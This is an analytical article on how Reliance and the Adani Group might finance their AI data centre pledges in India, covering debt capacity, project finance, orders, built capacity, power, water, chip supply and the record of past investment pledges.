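After about Rs 27,500 crore of tax and perhaps as much again in interest, Reliance had around Rs 1.5 lakh crore of its FY26 EBITDA left. This is a rough estimate of operating cash flow because it ignores changes in inventory and unpaid bills. Reliance therefore spent nearly all the cash it generated, before it had built much for AI.

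V. Srikanth, Reliance's finance chief, told analysts in April that the company had deliberately kept its capital expenditure in line with its "cash profit" (Reliance Industries, *RIL Q4 2025* transcript, 2026). He also said net debt was 0.64 times EBITDA, against a ceiling of one. The April release gives 0.60 because it uses the full year, while Srikanth used the latest quarter.

On FY26 earnings, Reliance could have added only about Rs 83,000 crore of net debt before reaching that ceiling, enough to fund seven months of the pledge. On its much better earnings in the first half of FY27, it could add enough for about nine months. Reliance also held Rs 2.5 lakh crore in cash in March, enough for 21 months, but spending it would raise net debt just as borrowing would.

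Whether Reliance can pay for its pledge over seven years depends mostly on how fast its earnings grow and how much of the pledge is new spending. The next table assumes that Reliance initially generates Rs 1.5 lakh crore a year in cash after interest and tax, and that its existing capital expenditure stays at Rs 1.44 lakh crore a year.

| Growth in cash and EBITDA | Share of the pledge that is new spending | Extra net debt after seven years | Net debt to EBITDA |
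|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | All | Rs 4.4 lakh crore | 1.4 |
| 5% a year | All | Rs 7.3 lakh crore | 2.9 |
| 10% a year | Half | None | 0.2 |
| 5% a year | Half | Rs 2.3 lakh crore | 1.2 |

The calculation leaves out dividends and interest on new debt, which would make the ratios worse, and any earnings from AI, which would improve them. Three of the four cases exceed the ceiling of one. None would ruin Reliance, and many infrastructure companies have higher ratios than even the worst case, but lenders would then charge Reliance more to borrow.

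Growth of 10 percent a year is plausible, since Srikanth said EBITDA had more than doubled in five years. But the latest jump is a poor guide to future growth. Oil refining and chemicals produced a little over 80 percent of the growth in operating profit in July to September, according to Business Standard's *Powered by fuel earnings, Reliance Industries tops Sep quarter estimates* (2026). Fuel prices were 50 to 78 percent higher than a year earlier because of the crisis in West Asia. Reliance can't count on a crisis to keep prices that high until 2033, and refining profits could easily fall after a good year.

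### New spending or a new name for old spending

Reliance's capital expenditure has changed little since the summit. It was Rs 40,560 crore in January to March and close to Rs 39,000 crore in April to June, Srikanth said in the July call (Reliance Industries, *RIL Q1 FY2026*, 2026). The pledge averages about Rs 35,700 crore a quarter, so spending at that rate on top of everything else would have almost doubled the quarterly total.

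The half-year total of about Rs 78,000 crore is up from Rs 69,885 crore a year earlier, a figure reported in Reliance Industries' *Media Release RIL Q2 FY2025 26 Financial and Operational Performance* (2025). But the rise began before the summit, so it is weak evidence of AI spending.

Reliance could fund data centres partly with money that Jio used to spend on its network. Jio put more than Rs 1 lakh crore of assets into service between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly for 5G. Managers said in October that the 5G rollout was largely complete and that spending on it was starting to taper, according to AlphaSense. As that spending falls, Reliance can build data centres without raising its total budget by their full cost.

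Reliance's other businesses also need its cash. In July Srikanth listed its uses as refining and chemicals, New Energy, fast grocery delivery, consumer products and "the data center". New Energy plans to expand its solar module capacity from just over 6 GW to 20 GW and is also building battery factories. Some of this energy spending may count towards the Rs 10 lakh crore.

The pledge is also large by Reliance's standards. The group invested Rs 6.48 lakh crore over the past five years, Outlook Business reported, or about Rs 1.3 lakh crore a year. AI alone would need 10 percent more than that each year. The pledge is therefore most believable as a mix of new money, money that used to go to Jio's network, and energy projects that Reliance would have built anyway.

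In October, Reliance's managers told investors that 44 MW of data centre capacity was in progress and due in four to six months, and that they were planning another 120 MW. The 44 MW is smaller and later than the 120 MW Akash Ambani had promised by the end of 2026. At $40 million per megawatt, including servers, it would cost about $1.8 billion, or Rs 16,000 crore, which Reliance can easily afford. Adding the next 120 MW brings the total to around Rs 61,000 crore, which is only five months of spending if the pledge is spent evenly.

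Managers also described a separate project for a hyperscaler, probably the one with Meta at Jamnagar, where Reliance will provide the building, power and telecoms. If the customer brings its own servers, Reliance will need much less money per megawatt.

The chips wear out quickly, so their depreciation would reduce Reliance's profits even if the company can pay for them. If three-quarters of the pledge buys servers that last five years and the rest buys buildings that last 20, Reliance would be charging about Rs 1.16 lakh crore a year in depreciation by the fifth year, more than its entire net profit in FY26. Its AI business would have to earn enough after running costs to cover both that depreciation and the interest just to keep the group's profit unchanged. ANI's *Reliance AI Strategy* (2026) reported that Ambani told shareholders in June he wanted a "profitable" AI business. If the first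 sites lose money, the directors will have a good reason to slow down, even if Reliance can still borrow.

### What the Jio listing changes

Jio Platforms listed on the stock market on 28 October 2026, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Jio Platforms Q2 Results* (2026). Mukesh Ambani said investors had applied for more than 22 times as many shares as were on offer. Such demand makes it easier for Jio to sell more shares later, but it doesn't show how much money the listing provided for data centres. A company receives money to invest only from the new shares it issues, because existing shareholders keep the proceeds when they sell theirs.

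Jio had little debt even before the listing. Business Today's *Jio cuts net debt 79% to ₹8,822 crore* (2026) reported that its net debt fell by 79 percent in a year to Rs 8,822 crore at the end of September. Its EBITDA is running at about Rs 87,500 crore a year, so it could borrow nearly Rs 79,000 crore before its net debt reached one year's EBITDA. That would help less than it appears, because Reliance includes Jio's debt in the group total, so the borrowing would also count toward Reliance's own ceiling.

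If Jio and Reliance split the pledge equally, Jio's share would be about Rs 71,000 crore a year, close to its entire FY26 EBITDA. Jio can't pay that from its earnings while maintaining a phone network, so Reliance will probably have to pay more than half or bring in partners.

The listing also makes it harder for the Ambanis to move money between their companies. SEBI requires a listed company to get approval from its other shareholders for large deals with its parent. If Reliance wanted Jio to pay for data centres owned by another Reliance company, Jio's new investors could vote against the deal.

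Reliance could realistically raise money from partners, as it has before. In 2020 it sold about a third of Jio Platforms to Facebook (now Meta), Google and other investors for Rs 1.52 lakh crore. It had already built the network by then, and it used the money mainly to reduce debt. Selling a stake in its AI business for a similar amount would cover little more than one year of the pledge, and investors would want the business to have customers first.

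Reliance can also keep borrowing in the ordinary way. Its directors were due to consider selling debentures, a kind of bond, at their 30 October meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Reliance Industries Adds Debt Proposal to Oct. 30 Results Agenda* (2026). The notice gave no amount, so the possible sale is hard to connect with AI.

### Adani's budget

Adani's pledge comes to about $10 billion a year, or Rs 93,000 crore at the December exchange rate. Adani Enterprises plans to invest Rs 35,000 to 40,000 crore a year for the next two years, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Adani Group* (2026). That budget covers airports, 1.2 GW of data centres and a Rs 26,000 crore plastics complex in Mundra, Gujarat. The earnings figures in the table come from a results presentation by Adani Enterprises (2026).

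| | Rs crore a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pledge at an even pace | 93,000 | $10 billion |
| Planned spending by Adani Enterprises, all businesses | 35,000–40,000 | $3.8–4.3 billion |
| EBITDA of Adani Enterprises, FY26 | 16,464 | $1.8 billion |
| EBITDA of the whole Adani Group, year to September 2025 | 92,943 | $10 billion |
| The group's cash after interest and tax, same year | 65,016 | $7 billion |

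The company to which the IT ministry attributed the pledge plans to spend, across all its businesses, only about 40 percent of the yearly amount the pledge requires. Even the whole group's EBITDA would only just cover the pledge, before interest, tax or other investments such as new ports. The separate $55 billion for renewable energy would be additional. Adani Ports, Adani Power and Adani Green Energy are also separate listed companies, each with its own shareholders and building plans, so they can't simply hand their money to a data centre venture.

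Adani Enterprises also has less room to borrow than Reliance. Its net external debt, excluding shareholder loans, more than doubled in the two years to March 2026, reaching Rs 64,051 crore, or 3.9 times EBITDA. Much of the new debt paid for an airport, roads and two factories that had just opened or were still under construction.

Those projects have begun to add to earnings. EBITDA rose 56 percent to Rs 11,958 crore in the first half of FY27, and a new copper plant contributed Rs 2,033 crore of that total, according to IANS's *Adani Enterprises' Q2 revenue jumps 74 pc to Rs 38,023 crore* (2026). At that pace, the March debt would be about 2.7 times a year's EBITDA. Adani Enterprises also sells businesses to raise cash, and in FY26 it made a gain of Rs 9,215 crore from selling a food company stake and some cement units. It calls itself an incubator that builds businesses and then spins them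 off as listed companies, so it may one day raise money by listing AdaniConneX too.

### Why the budget is not a fair test

Comparing the pledge with the budget makes Adani's plan look worse than it is, mainly because of AdaniConneX. Adani Enterprises owns only half of the venture and includes its share of the profit in the consolidated accounts, but not the venture's revenue or debt. If AdaniConneX borrows to build a hall, the loan isn't counted in the Rs 64,051 crore and the hall isn't counted in the parent's capital expenditure. Adani Enterprises' budget would normally include only the money that Adani Enterprises puts into the venture.

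At $10 million per megawatt, 1.2 GW of data centres would cost $12 billion, or about Rs 1.1 lakh crore. That is more than Adani Enterprises plans to spend on all its businesses in two years under its new budget. Either the 1.2 GW will take much longer than two years to build, or lenders and EdgeConneX will pay for most of it. Probably both are true.

Other Adani companies will build many of the power plants and transmission lines with their own loans. The $55 billion is separate, so this affects the comparison less than it might seem, but it matters to lenders, who look at how much the whole group owes.

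Adani may also spend more in the later years. In its April presentation, Adani Enterprises said it was committed to building a 2 GW platform by 2030, although the February release had called 2 GW "existing". At a uniform cost of $20 million per megawatt, Adani would spend $40 billion by 2030 and $60 billion in the following five years. The first $40 billion would still average $8 billion a year over five years, about twice the current budget for all of Adani Enterprises' businesses, so Adani would need outside money even if it spent more later.

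### How a lease pays for a data centre

Developers usually build large data centres with project finance. The developer sets up a separate company for the site, signs a long lease with a tenant such as Google, and borrows against the rent. Lenders care more about the tenant's credit than the developer's, because the rent repays the loan. If the project fails, they can normally claim the site and the lease but only a limited amount from the developer.

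A 100 MW data centre might cost $1 billion without servers, with lenders providing $700 million over 15 years at 9 percent interest. The site would then have to pay them about $87 million a year. If the tenant's rent left $120 million after running costs, the site would earn 1.38 times its annual debt payments. Lenders often ask for roughly that margin in case repairs cost more or the tenant pays late. The owners would provide the other $300 million. For AdaniConneX, that would be $150 million each from Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX, its joint venture partners.

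The announcement of this site would still describe a $1 billion investment. Adani Enterprises would have paid 15 percent of it.

On the same terms, lenders would provide $70 billion of the $100 billion, and each partner $15 billion. Adani Enterprises' share would then be about $1.5 billion a year, or Rs 14,000 crore, which fits within its budget. This arrangement is probably the only way the pledge can work. It also makes the phrase "a direct investment of USD 100 billion" overstated, because most of the money would come from banks and bondholders who have not committed to provide it.

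AdaniConneX has raised money this way before. In 2024 a group of international banks agreed to lend it up to $1.44 billion, a large loan for an Indian data centre company but 2 percent of $70 billion. Indian banks could not supply the rest alone, because the central bank limits each bank's exposure to a group of connected companies to a quarter of the bank's core capital. The Adani Group already borrows from state-owned and private Indian banks, foreign banks and buyers of dollar bonds, and it would need much more from all of them.

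The loans will depend on the leases, because a bank won't usually lend 70 percent of the cost of a hall with no tenant. AdaniConneX can therefore build only about as fast as it signs customers, unless its owners pay for more of the work themselves. Borrowing for servers would also be harder. A lender would want its money back in about five years, before the chips became obsolete, so the yearly repayments would be much higher. If a large part of the $100 billion is for Adani's own GPUs, the 70 percent assumption is too optimistic.

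Reliance can't borrow this way for the AI services it plans to sell to millions of customers, because none of them will sign a 15-year lease. Lenders would depend on Reliance's refineries and phone network for repayment. That makes the first loans easier to get, because Reliance is a strong borrower, but it leaves Reliance with more of the loss if few people pay for AI.

### What rating agencies and investors think

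Srikanth told analysts in July that Moody's had upgraded Reliance to Baa1 and that S&P rated it one step higher, at A-. Both ratings are comfortably within investment grade, the range that cautious lenders prefer. Moody's would have had little reason to upgrade Reliance if it expected the company to borrow most of the Rs 10 lakh crore Ambani promised. It more likely expects Reliance to spend gradually, use partners' money, or spend less than promised.

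The Indian agency CARE Ratings raised Adani Enterprises' long-term rating to AA with a stable outlook during the July to September quarter, the highest in the company's history, IANS reported. The rating is on India's domestic scale, so it does not rank above Reliance's A- from S&P, which is on a global scale.

These ratings assess whether lenders will get their money back, so they are good evidence that Reliance and Adani Enterprises can borrow. They are a poor guide to whether either will spend what it pledged, because a company can protect its rating by cancelling a project.

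Investors in Reliance also have more immediate concerns, including its retail business. Business Standard's *Recovery in retail growth, margins key triggers for Reliance Industries* (2026) attributed the recent increases in earnings forecasts to oil and chemicals, and called a recovery in retail crucial for the share price. If retail stays weak, shareholders may be less patient with an AI business that loses money for several years.

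In August 2022, well before the AI pledge, the research firm CreditSights gave the harshest judgement of Adani's finances, calling the group "deeply overleveraged" and warning that it was using debt to expand into too many new businesses. CreditSights softened its view a few weeks later, after talking to the company and correcting some figures. The worry applies at least as much to the AI plan, which would need perhaps $70 billion of loans.

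Accusations against the Adani Group have interrupted its fundraising twice. In January 2023 Hindenburg Research, an American firm that bet on falling share prices, accused the group of fraud and share manipulation. Adani Enterprises cancelled a Rs 20,000 crore share sale within days, although it had found buyers for all the shares. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged Gautam Adani, the group's chairman, over an alleged plan to bribe Indian officials, and Adani Green Energy's subsidiaries dropped a $600 million bond sale. The group denied both sets of accusations. SEBI, India's markets regulator, dismissed some of Hindenburg's claims in 2025.

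The group recovered both times. Adani Enterprises raised about Rs 25,000 crore from its shareholders in late 2025, more than it had given up in 2023. Legal trouble has therefore mostly delayed Adani's projects rather than stopped them. But a programme that has to borrow every year until 2035 is more exposed to bad news than one funded from earnings, and foreign banks and bond buyers are likely to be the first to hesitate.

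The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 should have less effect on Reliance, which makes its money from fuel, shops and phone plans. Plenty of investors bought Jio's shares that same autumn. Adani is more likely to be affected through its customers. Google and Microsoft can pay rent from their profits, but younger AI companies often depend on investors to pay it. A bank will lend less against a lease if it doubts the tenant will still be there in ten years.

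## What has been built and sold by December 2026

Ten months after the summit, the companies had sold far more data centre space than they had opened. AdaniConneX had signed contracts for more than 1,200 MW and was operating about 65 MW. Reliance had found a tenant for a 168 MW building at Jamnagar, but doesn't appear to have started running the first 120 MW of its own computers there.

### Reliance's first 120 MW

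Akash Ambani told shareholders in June that he expected the first phase to be ready by the end of 2026, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). In October, Reliance's managers told investors that a smaller capacity, 44 MW, was in progress and due in four to six months, or between February and April 2027. No report of an opening had appeared by the first week of December.

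The 44 MW is probably for the "initial fleet" of Nvidia GB300 chips that Akash Ambani described in June, which would need about 45 MW. At 130 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, 44 MW could run about 24,000 GB300s, or about 19,000 if the 44 MW includes power for cooling.

Reliance seems to have split the first phase into parts. Developers often open a large site hall by hall, since the first hall can earn money while builders finish the rest. But Mukesh Ambani promised more than 120 MW in the second half of 2026. On the October schedule, none of that capacity would be running by the end of the year, and a little over a third would be running by April.

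A delay of a few months is common on a first site and matters little to a seven-year plan, but this was the only part of the Rs 10 lakh crore pledge with a date, so outsiders have nothing else to check yet.

### A building for Meta

Reliance has a clearer agreement for another building at Jamnagar. On 10 June, Reliance and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced that Reliance would deliver a 168 MW data centre there within two years, "with an option to scale", and Meta would lease capacity in it. The building is "built-to-suit", meaning designed for one tenant's needs. Reliance will also operate it and supply the renewable power, water and network connections. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reproduces much of the companies' joint statement.

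This project has reached the customer contract stage, and both parties have confirmed it. Adani cannot show the same for most of its orders. The companies did not publish the rent, the length of the lease or the cost. They said only that Meta would lease capacity "from the facility", which may not mean all 168 MW, although a landlord would rarely design a building for a tenant that wanted only half of it.

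At $10 million per megawatt without servers, the Meta building would cost about $1.7 billion. Meta would normally bring its own servers, which could cost another $5 billion. The first 120 MW would cost about $4.8 billion including chips. Excluding Meta's servers, Reliance's projects with dates would therefore cost about $6.5 billion, or 6 percent of its pledge. Reliance has not said whether the Meta building counts toward the pledge.

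The lease is hard to reconcile with Reliance's description of Jamnagar as a "sovereign AI backbone". Sovereign computing has no fixed definition, but it usually means that a country's own companies control the machines and its own laws govern the data. According to the joint statement, the new building will serve "Meta's global infrastructure". Meta, an American company, will decide what runs there, and American courts can order it to hand over data it stores abroad. The building will also have 40 percent more capacity than the whole first phase of Reliance's own computers, and almost four times the 44 MW due first.

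Ambani argued that the deal "demonstrates India's readiness to be at the forefront of the global AI revolution" and would make Jamnagar a landmark for large-scale AI computing. That is a good argument for India as a host, since the country gets construction work, engineers with experience of very large sites and some tax revenue. But it is weak evidence that Indians will control more computing.

A stronger argument is that Meta's rent can subsidise the sovereign project by helping to pay for things Reliance's own computers also need, such as a substation, the transmission line from Kutch and a water supply. Reliance could also borrow against the lease. But if Meta uses its option to expand while Reliance's own halls remain small, Jamnagar will mostly be exporting computing power.

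### The 2 GW that Adani did not have

Adani Enterprises (2026) reported just over 50 MW of operating data centre capacity in its results for the nine months to December. Two weeks later, in February, it described AdaniConneX's "2 GW national data centre platform" as "existing". That wording helps explain the common error that the group already had 2 GW of data centres when it made its pledge.

*Data Centers*, a chapter of Adani Enterprises' annual report for FY26, lists more than 55 MW live and more than 560 MW in AdaniConneX's order book, and describes 2 GW as its "ambition" for 2030. Anyone who took "existing" to mean "operating" overstated the capacity about 40-fold. Adani may have meant that it had land and plans for 2 GW, but most readers would not understand "existing" that way.

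Adani Enterprises (2026) reported on 29 July that AdaniConneX had handed over 9.6 MW to a customer in Pune, bringing its operating capacity to 65.4 MW. That is 1.3 percent of the 5 GW target, up from about 1 percent in February.

Since almost none of the 2 GW existed, the $100 billion has to cover nearly all of the 5 GW, or about $20 million per megawatt. The higher figure of $33 million is wrong because it assumes that Adani had already paid for 2 GW. In a June release about manufacturing, Adani Enterprises (2026) also described a "USD 100 billion commitment to develop 5 GW".

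Most of what AdaniConneX runs today was not designed for the newest AI servers either. Its first site, in Chennai, has 17 MW live and room for 33 MW. It supports racks of 6 to "50 kW+", but a Blackwell rack needs about 130 kW. AdaniConneX could probably upgrade some halls with liquid cooling, but these are small, fairly ordinary data centres that suit business software and cloud storage.

AdaniConneX added 14.4 MW of capacity in the first half of 2026, 4.8 MW in Hyderabad and the rest in Pune. To reach 2 GW by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 430 MW a year, about 15 times its first-half pace. Big campuses open in much larger blocks, so the pace is likely to rise steeply once the first one is ready, but AdaniConneX has not yet finished anything close to the size of the buildings it has now sold.

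### Adani's orders

Sales have gone much better than construction. AdaniConneX won a large order in each of three consecutive quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | New order | Place | Order book afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 358 MW | Hyderabad | More than 560 MW |
| April–June | 400 MW | Visakhapatnam | More than 960 MW |
| July–September | 240 MW | Navi Mumbai | More than 1,200 MW |

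Adani Enterprises reported the Hyderabad order in April, and IANS reported the location of the latest order. Subtracting the Hyderabad order gives AdaniConneX an order book of about 200 MW at the start of the year, which it increased roughly sixfold in nine months. The three orders make up five-sixths of the total.

This is the best evidence so far that Adani's pledge was serious. The company describes all three as "hyperscale" orders, so the customers are probably large cloud companies that can pay rent for 15 years, but it has not named them or said when it must deliver. The order book also includes the halls that are already running.

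AdaniConneX also says existing customers have reserved another 1 GW, according to a note by the investment bank Jefferies described in Free Press Journal's *Adani Group Bets Big On Infrastructure & Data Centres*. A reservation usually gives a customer first claim on space for a while, sometimes for a fee, and is much easier to drop than a lease. If every reservation became a contract, AdaniConneX would have customers for 2.2 GW, enough to fill everything it hopes to build by 2030.

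Customers have ordered 24 percent of the 5 GW. AdaniConneX has yet to finish about 1.13 GW of that, which would cost around $8 billion to $11 billion to build, excluding servers. The contracts therefore justify borrowing and spending about a tenth of the $100 billion.

Adani Enterprises' data centre joint venture still has to build about 95 percent of what it has sold. Arun Bansal, the company's chief executive, said in the autumn that Adani Enterprises was moving from a "build-out phase to value realisation phase" (The New Indian Express, *Adani Enterprises plans Rs 35,000-40,000 crore annual capex*, 2026), which may be a fair description of its airports but not of its data centres.

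### The Telangana plan

On 7 December Jeet Adani, a son of the group's chairman, told an investment conference in Hyderabad that AdaniConneX planned to spend about Rs 1 lakh crore on data centres in Telangana over five years. The company would aim for 1.5 GW and use renewable power, according to IANS's *Plan to invest Rs 1 lakh crore in Telangana's data centre business* (2026). In the remarks IANS reported, he did not connect the plan with the $100 billion.

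Adani's Rs 1 lakh crore plan for Telangana very likely falls inside its earlier pledge. The same joint venture would build the data centres, within the same period and with the same kind of power. According to the Jefferies note, the group's target was still 5 GW by 2035 in late November, two weeks before the announcement. If Telangana were additional, the target should have risen to 6.5 GW. Until Adani says otherwise, the plan is best treated as part of a first breakdown of the pledge by state, not as an addition to the total.

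The 358 MW order is for Hyderabad, so part of the plan already has a customer. Microsoft is a plausible tenant because Adani named it as a partner in February and it is building a large cloud region in the city. The other 1.1 GW or so has only been announced.

The Telangana price of Rs 1 lakh crore is about $10.8 billion, or $7.2 million per megawatt, close to the $7.4 million that TCS expects to pay in the same city. Both are normal prices for buildings without servers. Adani's national pledge works out at $20 million per megawatt, but all 5 GW would cost $36 billion at the Telangana price.

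At $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, the remaining $64 billion would buy servers for about 1.6 to 2.1 GW of Adani's data halls, and some of it could go on power equipment or rising prices. Alternatively, the group may need much less than $100 billion to reach its target. Adani could then build every megawatt it promised and spend little more than a third of the pledged money, so megawatts are a better measure of its progress than dollars.

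The yearly cost in Telangana, Rs 20,000 crore, looks manageable for the Adani group because it is about a tenth of the Rs 2 lakh crore to Rs 2.2 lakh crore that Jefferies says the group's listed companies plan to invest each year until FY31. It would still be a big change for the state, where Jeet Adani said the whole group had invested a little over Rs 16,000 crore by September.

### Google at Visakhapatnam

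In December 2025 Andhra Pradesh agreed to transfer about 480 acres, spread over three places near Visakhapatnam, to an Adani company working with Google's Indian subsidiary. Google has since broken ground with its partners, AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra, but has no computers running there yet.

AdaniConneX's 400 MW order is almost certainly for this campus. Adani did not name the customer, but Google's is the only large project in the city with AdaniConneX as the announced builder. If so, Google has ordered perhaps 40 percent of its "gigawatt-scale" hub from one of its two partners, and it may have a similar arrangement with the other, Nxtra. An order of this size is much better evidence that the hub will be built than a ground-breaking ceremony, which costs a company almost nothing.

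It would also confirm that the Google and Adani pledges overlap by roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, which is what a 400 MW building would cost.

The main local disputes have been over land and water. Some farmers in the village of Tarluvada, where the largest of the three plots lies, objected to giving up their fields, and rights campaigners questioned whether a city with summer water shortages should host a site this large. Disputes like these can delay part of an Indian project for years, because courts often freeze work on a contested plot. They are less likely to stop a project that the state government supports as strongly as Andhra Pradesh supports this one.

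### TCS and OpenAI

TCS has made less visible progress. When it announced its Hyderabad site in September, it did not say whether OpenAI's 100 MW of computing capacity would go there.

TCS told analysts in 2025 to expect the first revenue between April and October 2027. A data centre of this size usually takes at least 18 months to build, so construction would have had to start by about April 2026 for it to open by October 2027. TCS does not appear to have announced that construction has started. OpenAI will probably move in during 2028, unless TCS is converting an existing building.

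Adani's new plan also makes Hyderabad a harder market. TCS wants to build up to 1 GW there, and Adani plans 1.5 GW in the same state. Together, the two plans amount to twice the capacity TCS estimated for all of India in 2025.

### Promised, contracted, under construction and open

The table uses the latest figure for each project, in megawatts.

| Project | Promised | Contracted | Under construction | Operating |
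|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance's own computers, Jamnagar | 120 first; "gigawatt-scale" later | None announced | 44 | None reported |
| Reliance's building for Meta, Jamnagar | 168, with an option for more | Up to 168 | Not announced | None |
| AdaniConneX, all sites | 5,000 by 2035 | More than 1,200 | No total published | 65.4 |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | About 1,000 | Probably 400, included in Adani's total | Ground broken; no figure published | None |
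| TCS for OpenAI | 100, with up to 1,000 possible | 100 | Not announced | None |

The contracts total nearly 1,500 MW, counting Google's order once. About 65 MW is operating, less than 5 percent of that total. Customers or builders must have committed to nearly all of those 65 MW before the summit, because data centres take longer than five months to build. So the summit pledges have probably not added any operating capacity yet, as one should expect after ten months.

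The missing figures for construction are a bigger problem. Contracts show what companies want to build, and operating capacity reflects projects they started two years earlier. Only the capacity under construction can show whether Adani is on course for 2030. Adani could publish that figure every quarter, alongside the contracted and operating capacity it already reports.

### Grid connections and stranded solar power

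Electricity seems to be a bigger obstacle for now than money or demand. In July, Adani Enterprises raised Rs 15,000 crore by selling shares to large investors, who bid for 3.8 times the base size of the issue.

A developer can build a data centre in about two years. A new high-voltage line can take three to five years, because the grid company has to study the extra load, order transformers, build a substation and get the right to cross hundreds of private plots. A finished data centre may therefore have to wait for power, or start with only part of its supply.

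In the June release, Adani Enterprises cited industry forecasts that India would have 5 to 8 GW of data centres by 2030. Adding a third for cooling gives a load of roughly 7 to 11 GW. Press reports attribute a much higher figure to the Power Ministry, 26.3 GW of extra demand by 2031–32. It isn't clear whether that is a forecast of what data centres will use or the total that developers have requested. The total requested would be much larger, since a developer may apply for connections in three states and build in one. As a forecast, 26.3 GW looks too high, since it would be more than a tenth of the 250 GW national peak reached in May 2024.

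India also has solar power that it can't deliver. A solar farm takes about a year to build, much less time than the transmission line needed to carry its output. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis and JMK Research estimated in 2025 that a shortage of transmission had stranded more than 50 GW of renewable capacity. In Rajasthan, grid operators have ordered some farms to switch off at midday because the lines were full.

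A data centre beside the solar farms could use some of that power. Reliance is doing something similar with its own transmission line from Kutch to Jamnagar, both in Gujarat. This should save it from waiting for others, but the line was still unfinished in June. Adani owns a transmission company and one of the world's largest solar parks, also in Kutch. But its three big orders are for data centres in Hyderabad, Visakhapatnam and Navi Mumbai, hundreds of kilometres away, so they will depend on the national grid like other companies' data centres.

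### Power at night

If solar panels average a quarter of their rated output, a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW day and night needs 400 MW of them. The panels would supply the site directly for perhaps nine hours a day, and covering the other 15 would take 1,500 megawatt-hours of battery storage. At $125 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost about $190 million, which is 19% of the cost of a $1 billion building but only about 6% of the cost of $3 billion of servers.

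The same arithmetic for Adani's 5 GW, with a third added for cooling, gives around 27 GW of panels and 100 gigawatt-hours of batteries. These would cost about $30 billion, which the $55 billion Adani set aside for renewable energy could cover. Building them would be harder. The battery Adani announced for Kutch in late 2025 is very large by Indian standards and holds about 3.5 gigawatt-hours, so the project would need nearly 30 of that size. Batteries sized for one night would also run out over several cloudy days in the monsoon, although Gujarat's wind is strongest in those months and would help.

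Most companies use an easier method, buying as much renewable electricity over a year as they consume and drawing on the grid when the sun is down. Meta announced separate deals with the Indian firms CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy to support nearly 1 GW of renewable capacity. If that were all solar, it would produce about 250 MW on average, slightly more than a 168 MW data centre and its cooling would use. The yearly totals would match, but the grid's electricity at night would still come mostly from coal.

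AdaniConneX's first data centre, in Chennai, got 59 percent of its energy from renewable sources in FY26. That share is respectable for India, but it does not match the site's consumption even on a yearly basis. The company advertises "up to 100%" renewable power, and Adani's pledge uses the phrase "green-energy-powered", which can describe very different things.

### Water

Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which saves electricity. A typical site of this kind uses around 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 1 GW of computers would evaporate about 43 million litres a day, enough for 320,000 people at India's planning standard of 135 litres each.

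Reliance plans to cool Meta's building with desalinated seawater, which avoids competing with farms and households for water in a dry district. The building might use 7 million litres a day, and producing that much fresh water takes about 25,000 kilowatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the electricity the computers use. The salty waste water is a bigger concern than the energy use, because it can harm marine life if the plant releases it in one place.

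Visakhapatnam is on the coast and could do the same, but Hyderabad is inland and already pumps much of its water from distant rivers. With evaporative cooling, Adani's 1.5 GW of data centres would use some 65 million litres a day. AdaniConneX could choose sealed systems that lose very little water, but those need more electricity on hot days, when the grid is under most strain. Telangana will have to decide whether to accept higher demand for water or for electricity.

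### Imported chips

The chip shortage affects Reliance and Adani differently. Reliance has to obtain its own GPUs, and each gigawatt takes about 550,000 at the power use of today's racks. If Reliance's Rs 10 lakh crore is to pay for 2 to 3 GW, it will need more than a million GPUs and will have to compete with much larger buyers for them. Getting them is probably the part of its plan that is hardest to speed up with money alone.

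Adani's tenants will mostly bring their own chips. That protects AdaniConneX's income, since a tenant normally owes rent on a hall whether or not it has filled it. But a hyperscaler short of chips decides each quarter where to install them, and it may choose Texas over Hyderabad. A 358 MW contract therefore makes the building and the rent more certain than the 358 MW of working AI.

US export policy is a further risk. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. A later administration could bring back a limit during the seven to ten years that these pledges cover.

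Adani plans to make more of the equipment in India. In June, it and Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, announced that they intended to build enough AI racks there each year to fill several gigawatts of data centres. They would assemble servers, storage and liquid cooling around the chips, and make transformers and switchgear. The companies were still working on formal documents, and Jabil warned investors that they might not reach a binding agreement.

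Even if the factories open, the GPUs inside the racks will still come from abroad, mostly Taiwan. The transformers and switchgear could help sooner, because Indian data centres are waiting for grid connections as well as chips.

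## What became of earlier investment pledges in India

Indian states have held investment summits for more than twenty years, and companies have usually invested well under half of what they pledged at them. Reliance and Adani have a better record than most, but outside telecoms both have tended to finish projects late and build less than they announced.

### State investment summits

The best-known investment summit is Vibrant Gujarat, which Narendra Modi started in 2003 as the state's chief minister. Companies sign memorandums with the state government, and officials add up the amounts pledged. In January 2024 they counted Rs 26.33 lakh crore for 41,299 projects, according to Outlook Business' *Vibrant Gujarat Summit 2024* (2024). By comparison, Reliance and Adani together pledged about Rs 19 lakh crore at the AI summit.

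The table compares promises with the money companies actually invested. The Karnataka figures come from ThePrint's *Karnataka draws Rs 6 lakh cr at investors’ meet* (2025) and the Tamil Nadu figures from The Hindu. For Gujarat, the renewable energy figures come from Madhyamam's *Over 55% renewable energy MoUs signed in Vibrant Gujarat investors summits dropped* and the last row from Gujarat Samachar's *What picture do the investment figures paint for the Vibrant Gujarat Summit?*

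| Pledges | Promised (Rs lakh crore) | Invested (Rs lakh crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka, 2000 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Tamil Nadu, 2019 | 2.68 | 1.01 | 38% |
| Karnataka, 2010 | 3.94 | About 0.55 | 14% |
| Karnataka, 2012 | 6.77 | About 0.61 | 9% |
| Gujarat, renewable energy, 2003–2017 | 5.48 | 0.40 | 7% |
| Gujarat, August 2021 to July 2022 | 9.45 | 0.22 | 2% |

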